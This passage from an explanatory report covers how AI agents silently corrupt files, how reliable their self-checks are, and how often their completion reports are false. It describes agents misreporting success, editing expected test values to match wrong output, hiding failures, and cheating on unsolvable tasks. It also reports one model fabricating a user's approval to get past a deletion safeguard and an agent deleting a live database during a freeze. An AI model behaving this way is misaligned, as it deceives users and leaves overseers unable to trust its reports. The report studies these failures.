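Ten customers appear twice in the customer table, perhaps because they moved and someone entered the new address without deleting the old one. Each has five orders. A join returns one row for every matching pair, so each of these 50 orders appears twice:

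950 × 1 + 50 × 2 = 1,050 rows

The join works as defined, so it raises no error. If every order is worth €40, total sales rise from €40,000 to €42,000. The error can be much larger if the duplicated customers place larger orders. If their 50 orders are worth €400 each and the others €40, the true total is €58,000, but the joined table gives €78,000. The joined total is Σ aᵢcᵢ, where aᵢ is the amount of order i and cᵢ is the number of rows in the customer table that match it. The total is certain to be right if every cᵢ is 1.

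Counting the rows would reveal the 50 extra ones here, but a second error can hide them. An inner join drops orders without a matching customer. If 50 other orders have no match, the result has 1,000 rows again, with 50 orders missing and 50 counted twice. Lost leading zeros can cause such mismatches. If an earlier script saved `00217` as `217` in the orders but the customer table still contains `00217`, the two won't match when the agent reads both as text.

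In pandas, the option `validate="many_to_one"` stops a join with an error if a customer number occurs twice in the customer table, so the problem doesn't go unnoticed. The agent still has to decide what to do about the duplicates. Keeping the first row for each customer restores the correct total, but may assign orders to a customer's old region. The user may be the only person who knows which address is current.

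### Wrong filters and groupings

A script can also read every value correctly but calculate the wrong thing. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who leaves out trial accounts and wants to know in which region active customers brought in the most revenue on average in the previous quarter. A query might include the trial accounts, add up revenue instead of averaging it, or group by sales office instead of region, and still return a plausible region.

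In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 directly wrote a query for each of 100 database questions. Of these queries, 84 ran but only 20 gave the right answer, so at least 64 returned a wrong result without an error. Of the 20 right answers, 11 came from queries that failed a check of the steps used to reach the answer. For example, a query that doesn't exclude trial accounts can still return the right region this month but the wrong one next month.

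Asking Haiku 4.5 to write down the tables, filters and grouping before writing the query raised the number of correct answers from 20 to 24, too small a difference to show that this helps. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and the questions came from a difficult benchmark. A stronger agent that can look at the data and revise its query should do considerably better.

Some filters go wrong because of empty fields. In SQL, the condition `account_type <> 'trial'` drops trial accounts and every account whose type is missing. The corresponding filter in pandas normally keeps the accounts with a missing type. An agent that translates a working query from one to the other can therefore change the result even though the filter appears to mean the same thing.

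### Lost characters, headers and line endings

A text file stores characters as bytes, and an encoding defines which bytes stand for which character. If a script reads a UTF-8 file as Latin-1, an older encoding, the name José becomes `JosÃ©`. The script raises no error because every byte is valid in Latin-1.

The opposite mistake normally stops the script with an error. To get it running quickly, the agent may add `errors="ignore"` to the command that opens the file, but this discards every byte that isn't valid in the assumed encoding. José becomes `Jos`, and the script finishes without an error. Finding out the file's real encoding takes longer but preserves the name.

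A script can cause errors if it is wrong about whether a file has a header. If the file has no header and the script expects one, the first row of data becomes the column names and is missing from every total. If the file has a header but the script treats it as data, each column of numbers also contains a word, so pandas reads the whole column as text. Sorting by amount then puts 1,000 before 200, because text sorts character by character.

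A script may also change characters in a file that the user can't see. In the Hacker News thread, one commenter described a colleague who used a language model to update the comment at the top of each source file. The model wrote its own tool, which also changed every line ending. Windows programs often end a line with two invisible characters, while macOS and Linux use one. The text looks the same after the line endings change, but a comparison of the old and new versions can mark every line as changed, which makes the intended edit hard to find.

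### Choosing a method

| Method | Main risk | Does the mistake usually raise an error? | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Scattered changes anywhere in the file | No | Short documents that need changes throughout |
| Local edit, quoted text | The text doesn't match and the agent has to try again | Yes | A few changes in known places |
| Local edit, line number | The edit overwrites the wrong lines | No | Files that haven't changed since the agent read them |
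| Script | One wrong rule affects many rows | Only if the program rejects the data | The same change to many rows |

A local edit with quoted text is the safest way to change the phone number. A script is better for changing all 1,000 rows, provided it writes to a new file. If the script drops the zeros, the agent can correct one line and run it again on the original. After a faulty rewrite, someone has to find each altered value separately.

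Some tasks need both judgement and exact copying. Suppose a user has 500 customer comments in a table and wants each one labelled as a complaint, a question or praise. A script can't judge the comments reliably, but a model that rewrites the table with a new column may also alter the comments. The agent can avoid this by writing only the comment numbers and labels to a second file, then using a script to add the labels to the original table, so that the model never has to reproduce the comments. The model may still choose a wrong label.

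## Do agents check their own work, and do the checks find the errors?

An agent that has saved the customer number `00217` as `217` can still correct the mistake if it looks at the new file and notices the missing zeros. A self-check is a test or inspection that an agent runs on its own result. After merging the twelve monthly files, an agent might count the rows in `merged.csv`, print the first ten lines, or compare every row with the originals. Only the full comparison would find one wrong amount in August.

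### Comparing the agent's verdict with the real result

A benchmark score shows whether the final result is right, but not whether a self-check helped. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) assessed the two separately in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* They ran ten models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, three times each, in the plain harness Terminus 2. Six of the models were from the Qwen family, and the others were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.2.

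The analysis had three steps:

1. Three language models acted as judges. They read the record of each run and marked the first point at which the agent had a complete solution, right or wrong.
2. The judges noted whether the agent then checked this solution, and whether its first round of checks exposed an error, exposed none or gave no usable result.
3. The researchers replayed the agent's commands up to the marked point in a fresh container and ran the official grading code there. This worked for 2,498 of 2,549 runs.

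In one run, GLM-5.2 had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its first full proof was wrong. The agent ran the compiler, read the error message, corrected the faulty step and recompiled the proof successfully. The researchers would record this as a wrong solution, a detected error and a successful repair.

| Measure | Average | Range across models |
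|---|---|---|
| Complete solutions that the agent checked | 99.53% | 98–100% |
| Checks that gave a usable result | 99.36% | 99–100% |
| Wrong solutions in which the check exposed an error | 61.43% | 49–72% |
| Solutions with an apparent error that really were wrong | 92.65% | 85–99% |
| Correct solutions that passed the check | 90.25% | 87–93% |
| Passed solutions that were correct | 51.52% | 30–67% |
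| Detected errors that the agent repaired | 49.36% | 24–76% |

Agents almost always checked their work, but the checks missed nearly four in ten wrong solutions, and the agents fixed only about half of the errors that the checks found. Even so, the work after the first solution raised the average share of correct solutions from 31.93% to 57.34%.

The judges counted a check as exposing an error if its output contradicted the task, even if the agent overlooked this, so agents may have noticed fewer than 61.43% of their wrong solutions. A solution could also pass on weak evidence, such as a folder listing that showed only that the file existed. The detection rate covers only the first round of checks. For GPT-5.5, repairs of errors exposed in that round account for roughly two thirds of the improvement between first and final solutions, and the rest probably came from later checks.

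The labels are not precise enough to justify the decimals. On 20 runs that people had reviewed, the individual judges got all the labels right 77% to 87% of the time. The researchers used majority votes to reduce such errors.

### How often agents check in other harnesses

Luo and colleagues caution that agents may check their work at different rates and in different ways in other harnesses. Terminus 2 doesn't tell the model to verify its solution, so the 99.53% isn't simply the result of an instruction. By contrast, the Codex harness told the agent to "proactively run tests" when it worked without approval prompts, according to *PhysCodeGym* (2026). The recorded versions of Claude Code had no equally broad instruction, but they stressed honest reporting of failed tests and skipped steps.

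Agents also seem to check less in everyday use. *Soei* (2026) examined 893 episodes in which agents edited code for real users. About one in four ended without any check after the last edit. When agents did check, they mostly ran the changed program, and only 4.5% of the checks were formal tests. A missing self-check matters less when a user is at the screen than in an overnight job, because the user may try the result anyway.

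### What a passed self-check is worth

The 51.52% in the table is easy to misread as the reliability of self-checks in general. It also depends on how often the agent gets the task right before checking. Let p be the share of solutions that are correct beforehand, c the share of correct solutions that pass, and m the share of wrong solutions that pass. Then:

chance that a passed solution is correct = pc / (pc + (1 − p)m)

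The expression pc is the share of all solutions that are correct and pass, and (1 − p)m is the share that are wrong and pass. The study's averages give c = 0.90 and m = 0.39.

| Correct before the check (p) | Correct after a pass |
|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.51 |
| 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.996 |

The first row is close to the average for first solutions in the study. The third row is a better guess for routine file work, such as merging consistent CSV files. A result that passes is more likely to be correct on an easy task, but mostly because the task is easy. At p = 0.90, a pass raises the chance of a correct result from 90% to about 95%.

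This assumes that c and m are the same on easy tasks as on hard ones, which nobody has established. The errors that remain in easy work may be harder to spot. In the study, the stronger models detected a smaller share of their own wrong solutions. GPT-5.5 detected 49.6% and the small model Qwen3.5-9B detected 69.75%, probably because a weak model makes more crude mistakes, such as a script that doesn't run. The solutions GPT-5.5 passed were still more likely to be correct (64%, against 30% for Qwen3.5-9B) because it started with far more correct solutions. If an agent gets 90% of its solutions right and its checks miss half of the wrong ones, a passed solution is correct about 94% of the time. If wrong solutions pass as often as correct ones, the figure stays at 90%.

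A check's alarms become less reliable as tasks get easier. Suppose a check flags 61% of wrong solutions and 10% of correct ones. If 31% of all solutions are correct (p = 0.31), about 93% of the flagged solutions are wrong. If 90% are correct (p = 0.90), only about 40% of the flagged solutions are wrong, because there are many more correct solutions to flag by mistake.

An agent that trusts a false alarm can damage a good file. *ClawLoop* (2026) describes an agent that sorted product categories by median and wrote a script to check the order. The script reported an error, but the agent worked out that the script was wrong, because it rejected categories with equal medians instead of checking that they were in alphabetical order. An agent tested in *Vestrum* (2026) was less careful. It compared 120 answers with the raw files behind them and rewrote 82, repairing five and damaging nine.

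### Passing tests at the end of a job

In two studies of coding agents, passing the last test run before submission was weak evidence that the work was correct. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of Python projects. They graded every request with hidden tests and never showed the agents the results. Agents ran their own tests before 97% of their 55,487 submissions. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Of the failed submissions, 59% followed a passing run.

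In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ten agents extended software features over two to ten stages. The new behaviour was correct in 52.7% of the stages where the agent's last test passed, compared with 50.4% of all stages.

These results are compatible with the more useful checks that Luo and colleagues observed, because their study graded the first complete solution, before any repairs. By the time an agent hands over its work, it has already fixed many of the errors its tests can expose, and the remaining errors are mostly ones the tests miss. The tests may have improved the work considerably, but the agent's closing statement that they all passed is little more informative than its usual success rate.

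Both coding studies tested work that differs from file work. A change to a program can break behaviour that nobody thought to test, while a merge of twelve files has a few conditions that a script can test completely. In file work too, though, errors spread when later work depends on an unchecked result. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains of requests, a request that followed an unnoticed mistake failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often than the same request on sound code, depending on the model. In 94.9% of cases after a failed stage, the agents that Wang and colleagues tested never noticed the earlier error.

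Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) read 1,794 Terminal-Bench runs for *Failure as a Process* and found that failures typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover. So the best time to check `merged.csv` is before the agent moves or deletes the original monthly files.

### Why the checks miss errors

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) examined 249 incorrect programs that agents had submitted as finished. The programs were for finite element analysis, which calculates how structures deform under load. Language-model judges classified the weaknesses in the agents' own checks, and one run could have several. The last column of the table translates each weakness into a check of the monthly merge.

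| Weakness | Runs | A similar check of the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Tests cover too few cases or outputs | 182 (73.1%) | The agent compares January's rows with the original and skips the other months |
| Tests cover only general properties | 175 (70.3%) | The agent counts the rows but doesn't compare them with the originals |
| Test and program share an error | 71 (28.5%) | The agent loads the old and new files with the same pandas settings, which drop leading zeros from both |
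| Agent adjusts the test or explains the result away | 30 (12.0%) | The agent finds 59,950 rows and lowers the expected number |
| Agent changes the program after its last test | 15 (6.0%) | The agent sorts the file after checking it and doesn't look again |
| Test is too lax | 11 (4.4%) | The agent only tests that the file isn't empty |

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol tested its program only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape. Kimi K3 got a material property wrong and made the same mistake when calculating the results its tests expected, so the tests passed. In a different task, Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its wrong output.

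The counts come only from wrong submissions, so they don't show how often agents with the same weak tests got the right answer. The three judges also agreed on every label in only 104 of the 249 cases, and a fourth model decided the rest. The physics is far from everyday file work, but the shared error is also a risk for data scripts, because an agent that writes both the script and the test will tend to make the same assumption in each.

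Tests that cover every requirement can still miss errors. Wang and colleagues found 239 stages in which the agent's tests addressed every requirement and passed, but the code failed. In 54.4% of them, the logic was wrong or the agent had misread the specification. They also examined the first expectation that the code violated in 60 such stages. The specification stated it in 34 and implied it in 12, and the existing code implied it in the other 14. In all 60, the agent had the information it needed, but its tests checked for something else.

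The same can happen with files. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete duplicate photos, meaning photos with the same content. The agent takes this to mean photos with the same file name, deletes all but one photo for each name, and then checks that no name occurs twice. The check passes, but the deleted photos may have been unique, because cameras reuse names such as `IMG_0001.jpg`.

*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) covers data analysis across collections of files, the closest of these settings to ordinary file work. One of the systems tested, DS-STAR, repeatedly checks its own plan and results. It scored zero on 580 of 1,054 tasks, and in 405 of those it returned a normal-looking but wrong result. In one typical mistake, an agent asked to place two top-five rankings side by side didn't specify which rows belonged together. It therefore paired every row of one with every row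 of the other, producing a tidy table with 25 rows instead of five.

### When the check shows the error

Agents sometimes submit work even when their own output shows a failing test. Cuadron and Gupta sampled 300 failed requests from earlier runs of five models. In at least 43, the agent's output named a test that later failed in grading, and the last mention of that test still reported a failure.

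Agents often dismiss failing tests as old or unrelated. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 367 stages ended with a failing test, and the agent gave this explanation in 321 of them. In only 23 had it confirmed the explanation by running the same test on the earlier code. The explanation can be right, since the new behaviour was correct in 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing test. But confirming it usually takes little work. For example, an agent that says three unreadable photos were damaged before it converted them can try opening the originals.

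An agent can also notice an error, try to fix it, and fail. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) tested agents that build financial models in spreadsheets. Claude Sonnet 5 recalculated its workbook in every completed task, but 40% of its financial models failed a test of whether the balance sheet balanced. In one, it saw a gap that had grown to 60,591 million by the last forecast column. It found a sign error but was still looking for the cause of the gap when it ran out of budget. Another agent began each check with a command that accidentally shut down its own shell. Three checks in a row returned no output, and the agent blamed other parts of the system. An agent that interprets empty output as "no problems found" would have concluded that all three checks passed.

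### Measuring before claiming

A harness can require an agent to look at its result before declaring the task done. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and G, 2026) tested this with computer-aided design. Four models wrote programs that produce mechanical parts, such as a plate with four holes. Each model attempted each of 13 tasks three times, for a total of 156 attempts per method.

With the simplest method, the model wrote its program once and got no feedback. With the strictest, the harness built the part and returned its measurements, such as the volume and the length of each hole. The harness accepted "done" only after the agent had seen measurements of its final version. It never indicated whether a measurement was right, so the agent still had to compare it with the request. A third method gave the same measurements but didn't require the agent to see those of its final version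 before finishing. A fourth used the same model as a separate checker.

In the study, a silent failure is a case where an agent declares a valid part finished although the part fails to meet a requirement. This is narrower than false success because it excludes programs that produced no valid part.

| Method | Silent failures | Completion claims that were right | Correct parts |
|---|---|---|---|
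| No measurements | 22 of 156 | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| Measurements, no rule | 14 of 156 | 67.6% | 64.1% |
| Measurements required before the claim | 5 of 156 | 96.0% | 77.6% |
| Separate checker | 4 of 156 | 95.5% | 61.5% |

The rule seems to matter more than the measurements alone. The drop from 14 silent failures to five could be due to chance (p = 0.056), and two of the four models ran without the rule three months after they ran with it. The share of claims that were right rose from 67.6% to 96.0%, which is much too large an increase to be due to chance.

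An agent can see a measurement that reveals an error and still not act on it. DeepSeek V3.2 made a bushing, a kind of sleeve, whose hole should have been 30 mm long, but the harness reported 15 mm. The agent remarked that the hole was only half the required length and still ended with "DONE".

The study is small, and one ambiguous task accounts for many of the failures. But a program can measure files exactly, as it can mechanical parts. A harness could keep the merge from ending until the agent has seen the row count for each month and the total of each amount column in the final `merged.csv`. A written request to verify would probably help less, since adding one barely reduced false successes in the tests with unanswered prompts.

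### Checks that the agent doesn't write

Yan and colleagues built a harness called RADAR that checks certain data operations as the agent works. It stops the agent from combining two tables of several rows each unless the agent states how the rows match or confirms that every combination of rows is intended. RADAR also rejects a filter for `United States` if it has a complete list of the column's values and that list contains only `USA` and `Canada`. If it has only a sample of the values, it allows the filter.

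DS-STAR produced 405 wrong results that looked normal, while RADAR produced 289. RADAR also explores the source files differently, so its checks don't account for the whole difference. Among delivered results, errors in transforming data fell from 12.4% with DS-STAR to 3.7% with RADAR, but errors in choosing data fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A program can detect that a join has no matching condition, but it usually can't tell which year's sales the user meant.

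A second agent can also write the tests. In an exploratory experiment by Hamdi and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra wrote the programs and Claude Fable 5.1 tested them. The tester worked from the task description, couldn't see the source code and decided when to submit. The pair's estimated chance of producing three correct programs in a row was 88.8%, compared with 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable when each worked alone and wrote its program in one go. But the experiment didn't include either model working alone with the ability to run its code, so part of the gain may have come from running the code.

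The reviewers in the study by Cuadron and Gupta did much worse. Ten models judged finished code, half of it wrong, and were right 53% of the time. Some accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, while others rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. The finite-element tester may have done better because it built up a set of tests over several rounds and ran all of them on each new version.

A reliable outside verdict helps even if it is very short. When Cuadron and Gupta sent the message "verification failed" after each failed request and allowed one repair, the average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. Starting a new conversation without the message didn't help. Naming the failing tests once helped two models about as much as rejecting their work three times without details. So a user who tells the agent that March is missing from `merged.csv` will probably get a better repair than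 one who says only that the file is wrong.

### Training a model on checks of its own mistakes

Developers can also train models to check their own work better. A common method trains a weaker model, the student, to imitate complete runs by a stronger one, the teacher. But those runs only include checks of the teacher's solutions, which contain different mistakes from the student's.

Luo and colleagues instead let the student work until it had a complete solution. The teacher, GLM-5.2, then took over the same conversation and files, checked the solution, repaired any errors and checked again. The researchers kept only the runs that ended with a correct result and trained the student only on the teacher's part of each run. They compared this with training on complete teacher runs for the same tasks.

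| Student | Before training | Complete teacher runs | Teacher's checks of the student's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.59% | 27.72% | 36.33% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.44% | 55.06% | 63.30% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.20% | 45.32% | 49.81% |

The percentages are success rates on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which the new method raised by 12.73 points on average. About 7.2 points came from what the student models did after their first complete solution, and 5.5 points came from better first solutions, although the training covered only checks and repairs. On a separate test of software repairs, training on complete teacher runs lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score by 25.87 points, while the new method lowered it by 2.20. All three student models are small, so a frontier model that already repairs three quarters of its detected errors may gain less.

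During the data collection, the teacher had written instructions for reliable checks, and several of them apply directly to files:

- Check the final files, after the last change to them.
- Work out the expected result in a different way from the script that produced the files.
- Confirm that files which should stay the same have not changed.
- Run any check that could alter data on a copy.
- If a check fails, find out whether the file or the check is wrong before changing the file.

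A user can put these rules into a request, though the study didn't measure their effect without the training. Following the second rule would reveal the lost zeros in `customers.csv`. Loading both versions with pandas again would show `217` in each, but comparing them as plain text would show `00217` in one and `217` in the other.

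## Can the agent's final report be believed?

Most users never see an agent's checks. They read its final message, such as "I merged the twelve files and moved the originals to `archive`", and decide whether to check `merged.csv` themselves. The agent can write the same message whether it checked its work thoroughly, poorly or not at all.

The more often agents claim completion after a failure, the less their final reports can be believed. Advani checked for these false successes in 9,876 customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, a public benchmark. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, played the agent, and a simulated customer asked for things like flight changes, refunds or help with a faulty device. A program then compared the final state of the data with the correct one, so the agent's wording could not affect whether a run counted as a success.

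| Tasks | Runs | Failed runs | False successes among failed runs | False successes among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 9.8% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10.5% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 6.2% |

The last two columns are easy to confuse because one is a share of failed runs and the other is a share of all runs. Nearly half of the failed airline runs ended with a false claim of success, but most airline runs succeeded, so only about one in ten of all airline runs was a false success. Across all three kinds of task, 616 of 9,876 runs (6%) were false successes.

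A user mainly needs to know how often an agent's claim of completion is true. If all 8,146 successful runs ended with such a claim, 93% of the claims were true. That falls to 89% if the 361 failed runs with unclearly worded reports also count as claims. Because the agents admitted many of their failures, both figures are higher than the 82% of tasks they completed, so a claim of completion was some evidence of success.

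### How Advani identified the false claims

Advani sorted the failed runs by the wording of the agent's last message. One set of patterns matched claims of completion, such as "successfully" or "has been", and another matched admissions of failure, such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a human. A message that matched only the first set counted as a false success, and one that matched only the second counted as an honest failure. Messages that matched both or neither counted as ambiguous.

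To test this method, a person labelled 200 of the failed runs before seeing the automatic labels, and the two labels matched for 91.5% of the runs. The sample left out the ambiguous runs, which are the hardest to classify.

The patterns can't distinguish an action the agent invented from one it took but got wrong. Suppose a customer is due a refund of $300 and the agent pays $200, then writes "your refund has been processed". The run fails and counts as a false success, although the agent did pay a refund. The 616 cases probably include both kinds, and in both the customer leaves thinking the matter is settled.

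The share of failures that ended in a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with the two Claude models at 30–35%. Qwen3-Max-Thinking made false claims despite much longer reasoning beforehand than other models. That reasoning consisted mostly of arguments that the action should have worked, rather than checks of whether it had.

### Why telecom had so few false claims

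In the telecom tasks, only 15 failures were false successes. In those tasks the simulated customer could see the state of the device, while in the airline and retail tasks only the agent could change the data. An agent may be less likely to claim a repair when the customer can reply that the phone still has no signal.

This explanation is plausible, but a single type of task can't prove it. Telecom tasks involve different problems, and handing an unresolved fault to a technician may be a more natural way to end the conversation. Several of Advani's patterns also refer to refunds, bookings or orders, so they could have missed claims that are typical of telecom. But missed claims can't account for the whole gap. Even if all the ambiguous telecom failures, about 80, were false successes, the share would be only 21%. A better test would run the same tasks twice, once with a customer who can see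 the state and once with one who can't.

### An older result from AppWorld

Advani repeated the count on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. The agent writes `success` or `fail` in a status field when it finishes, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Of the 1,879 failed runs with a usable status, agents marked 1,425 (75.8%) as `success`. About seven in ten of the agents' `success` reports were false.

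These numbers are now mainly of historical interest because the models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are generations behind those in current agents. Advani also excluded two of the four agent designs because they wrote `success` whenever they finished, whatever the result.

Agents that falsely claimed success had often read a lot of data without changing any, for example by looking up the same payments several times and then finishing. Agents also made false claims more often when they failed easy tasks. They claimed success in 88% of failures at the lowest level of difficulty and 70% at the highest. If file work is similar, a routine job will rarely fail, but the agent will be less likely to report the failure when it does.

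Neither benchmark involves shell work, so their rates don't apply to merging or renaming files. An agent with a shell can usually inspect the files before it reports, while a customer-service agent is limited to a fixed set of functions. But shell agents also report false success, as the tests with unanswered prompts showed. The sign that Advani found in AppWorld should also apply to shell work. For example, if an agent reports that it has renamed 200 photos but ran only `ls` and `cat`, which list and display files, the report is false.

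### Asking a second model to read the transcript

Long transcripts take time to read, so companies often have a second language model judge from the transcript whether the agent completed the task. Advani tested five such judges on 295 of the customer-service conversations, with five kinds of instruction. Each judge's answer gave a score for how likely the run was to be a false success.

Advani measured the judges by AUROC, which shows how well a score separates two groups. If F is a randomly chosen false success, T a randomly chosen real success and s the score, then:

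AUROC = P(s(F) > s(T)) + ½ · P(s(F) = s(T))

A perfect judge always gives the false success the higher score and reaches 1. A judge that guesses reaches 0.5.

The best result from any judge was 0.64, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when it didn't see the agent's closing message. It reached 0.63 when given the full task specification, including the expected actions, so missing information about the task wasn't its main problem.

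The judges tended to treat confident wording as evidence of completion. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated conversations with words like "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than those in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of the real outcome. A company that relied on these judges would be more likely to investigate an agent that admitted failure than one that falsely claimed success.

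In AppWorld, the judges saw only the agent's sequence of actions, and the best AUROC was 0.54. Advani concludes that they mistook a long series of actions for completed work. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the runs in that comparison had failed and the judges' scores had to separate false claims of success from admitted failures. A judge that correctly marked every run as failed would also have scored about 0.5.

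The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and a current model would probably do better. Its verdict would still depend on what the transcript contains. If a merge script drops some of March's rows and the agent prints only the first ten lines of `merged.csv`, a judge that can't open the file may see no sign of the missing rows.

### Simple text classifiers

Advani got better results from text classifiers, which are much simpler than language models. They count words and pairs of neighbouring words, and learn from labelled examples which ones are more common in false successes. They reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on customer-service tasks that were not in the training data. The AUROC was 0.94 when the same tasks could appear in both training and testing, so the classifiers had partly learned to recognise tasks that often go wrong.

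Advani selected the false successes by their closing words, so a classifier might just learn to recognize those words. But a classifier trained on conversations without the closing message did almost as well, scoring 0.92 compared with 0.93.

When one classifier flagged the most suspicious tenth of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of the runs it flagged were false successes. These figures probably come from the easier test with familiar tasks. Advani reports that the best judge caught only 13% at the same rate, but the comparison is unfair because the judge's figures imply that nearly half the runs in its test were false successes, compared with about 7% for the classifier. At that proportion, even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of the runs would catch at most about a fifth of the false successes. The AUROC scores don't depend on the proportion of false successes,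 so they are a better way to compare the classifier with the judge.

A classifier must be fitted to each setting because it relies on that setting's vocabulary. One trained on airline conversations learns words such as "reservation", which don't help with shop orders. When Advani moved classifiers between the two, the AUROC fell to about 0.69 or lower. Adding 100 labelled examples of each class from the new setting raised the simplest classifier's AUROC to 0.83. If 6% of runs are false successes, finding 100 of them means checking about 1,600 runs. A company with thousands of similar requests has enough runs to do this, but somebody tidying a folder doesn't. If a program can check the files after those 1,600 runs, it can also check them after later runs, so the classifier may not be needed.

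On AppWorld, Advani reports an AUROC of 0.95 for a classifier that used the agent's sequence of actions. This classifier, too, separated false claims of success from admitted failures, which the agent's status field already does. The 0.95 therefore doesn't show that the classifier can tell false claims of success from true ones.

The evidence from shell work is less encouraging. Yang and colleagues' classifier missed most of the false successes in the tests with unanswered prompts. A skipped deletion can leave little trace in the text.

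### What developers report about current models

Newer models seem to report their work more honestly, at least in their developers' tests. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, cites a test of code summaries from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 65% rate suggests that the test used situations likely to produce dishonest summaries, and that neither number is a good estimate for everyday work.

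Anthropic also documented how Mythos 5, its limited-access counterpart to Fable 5, behaved in the company's daily work. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the same system card, the record covers 886 real sessions and describes six recurring kinds of failure. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. A user would have trouble spotting either problem in a final message, because a guessed row count looks the same as a measured one.

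Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1, the next version, was less likely than previous models to falsely claim that it had completed a task in an automated audit. But it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and it more often complied when instructed to say something false that it judged fairly harmless.

Anthropic also found a few invented facts when it monitored its own staff's use. In one case, a safeguard required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and Fable 5.1 made up a quotation in which the user gave it. In another, the model had to count consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It reset the counter after claiming that a user, whose name it had made up, had written "well done Claude!". The group of cases that included the false approval made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions,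 and the group that included the counter fewer than 0.001%. A long job can involve many completions, though, so the risk per job is higher.

Results from a developer's tests may not hold in ordinary use if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2. An analysis of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. If this awareness makes the model more careful about its claims, its reports to real users will be less reliable than the audit suggests.

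An agent can also stop early and say so. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, the model sometimes ends a long task with a list of what remains or an offer to continue, more often at low and medium effort settings. The report is honest, but a program running the agent unattended may miss it because the harness can still label the run `success`. Anthropic suggests instructing the model to keep going while any requested work remains.

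### Tasks that can't be done as asked

Sometimes the only correct report is that the agent could not do the task. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools or sources that didn't match the request. Some agents concealed their failure and took other actions that nobody had requested, without reporting them. For example, if a user asks for a summary of `contract.pdf` and the program for reading PDFs fails, an agent might write a plausible summary based on the file name and never mention the failed program.

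Telling the agent not to cheat seems to help somewhat. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card from April 2026, gives results for coding problems that have no legitimate solution. Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them without that instruction and on 20.0% with it. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate fell only from 45.0% to 37.5%. These results measure cheating rather than false reports, but an agent that has rigged a test can then report that it passed.

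There is better evidence for enforcing a rule in the harness than for giving the agent an instruction. In the tests with mechanical parts, the agent's claims to have finished were right much more often when it had to look at measurements of the final version before making them.

Users can also ask for a report that is easier to check. For the monthly merge, the agent could list how many rows it read from each file, how many it wrote, and any files it skipped. The user could then compare a statement such as "March contributed 5,000 rows" with the file, which isn't possible with "everything went smoothly." None of these studies measured whether asking for this detail makes reports more honest.

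### When the agent says that data is gone

Reports of failure can be wrong too. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze meant to prevent any changes.

According to a post by Lemkin reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the agent then said that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, was impossible. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The agent may have invented its answer or not known about the available options. If Lemkin had believed it, the data might have been lost for good.

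The agent also wrote that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing. That explanation is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model generates an account of a failure the same way it generates a claim of success. Lemkin later told Fortune that the right response would have been to challenge the agent's account of the deletion.

Other agents have reported their damage accurately. Adversa AI's *Nine AI coding agent incidents that ended with deleted data*, a list compiled by a security company, includes a case from July 2026 in which Claude Opus 5 emptied every table of a live database. The agent had run a command with the address of the live database instead of a disposable one. It noticed the loss itself and told the developer without being asked, and the developer restored the data within hours. Agents rarely disclosed damage this openly in the 290 public reports of file misuse.

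## How can the resulting files be checked independently?

An outside check tests the files themselves instead of relying on the agent's own tests or final message, which can't establish whether `merged.csv` is correct. It needs a list of postconditions and a program that tests them.

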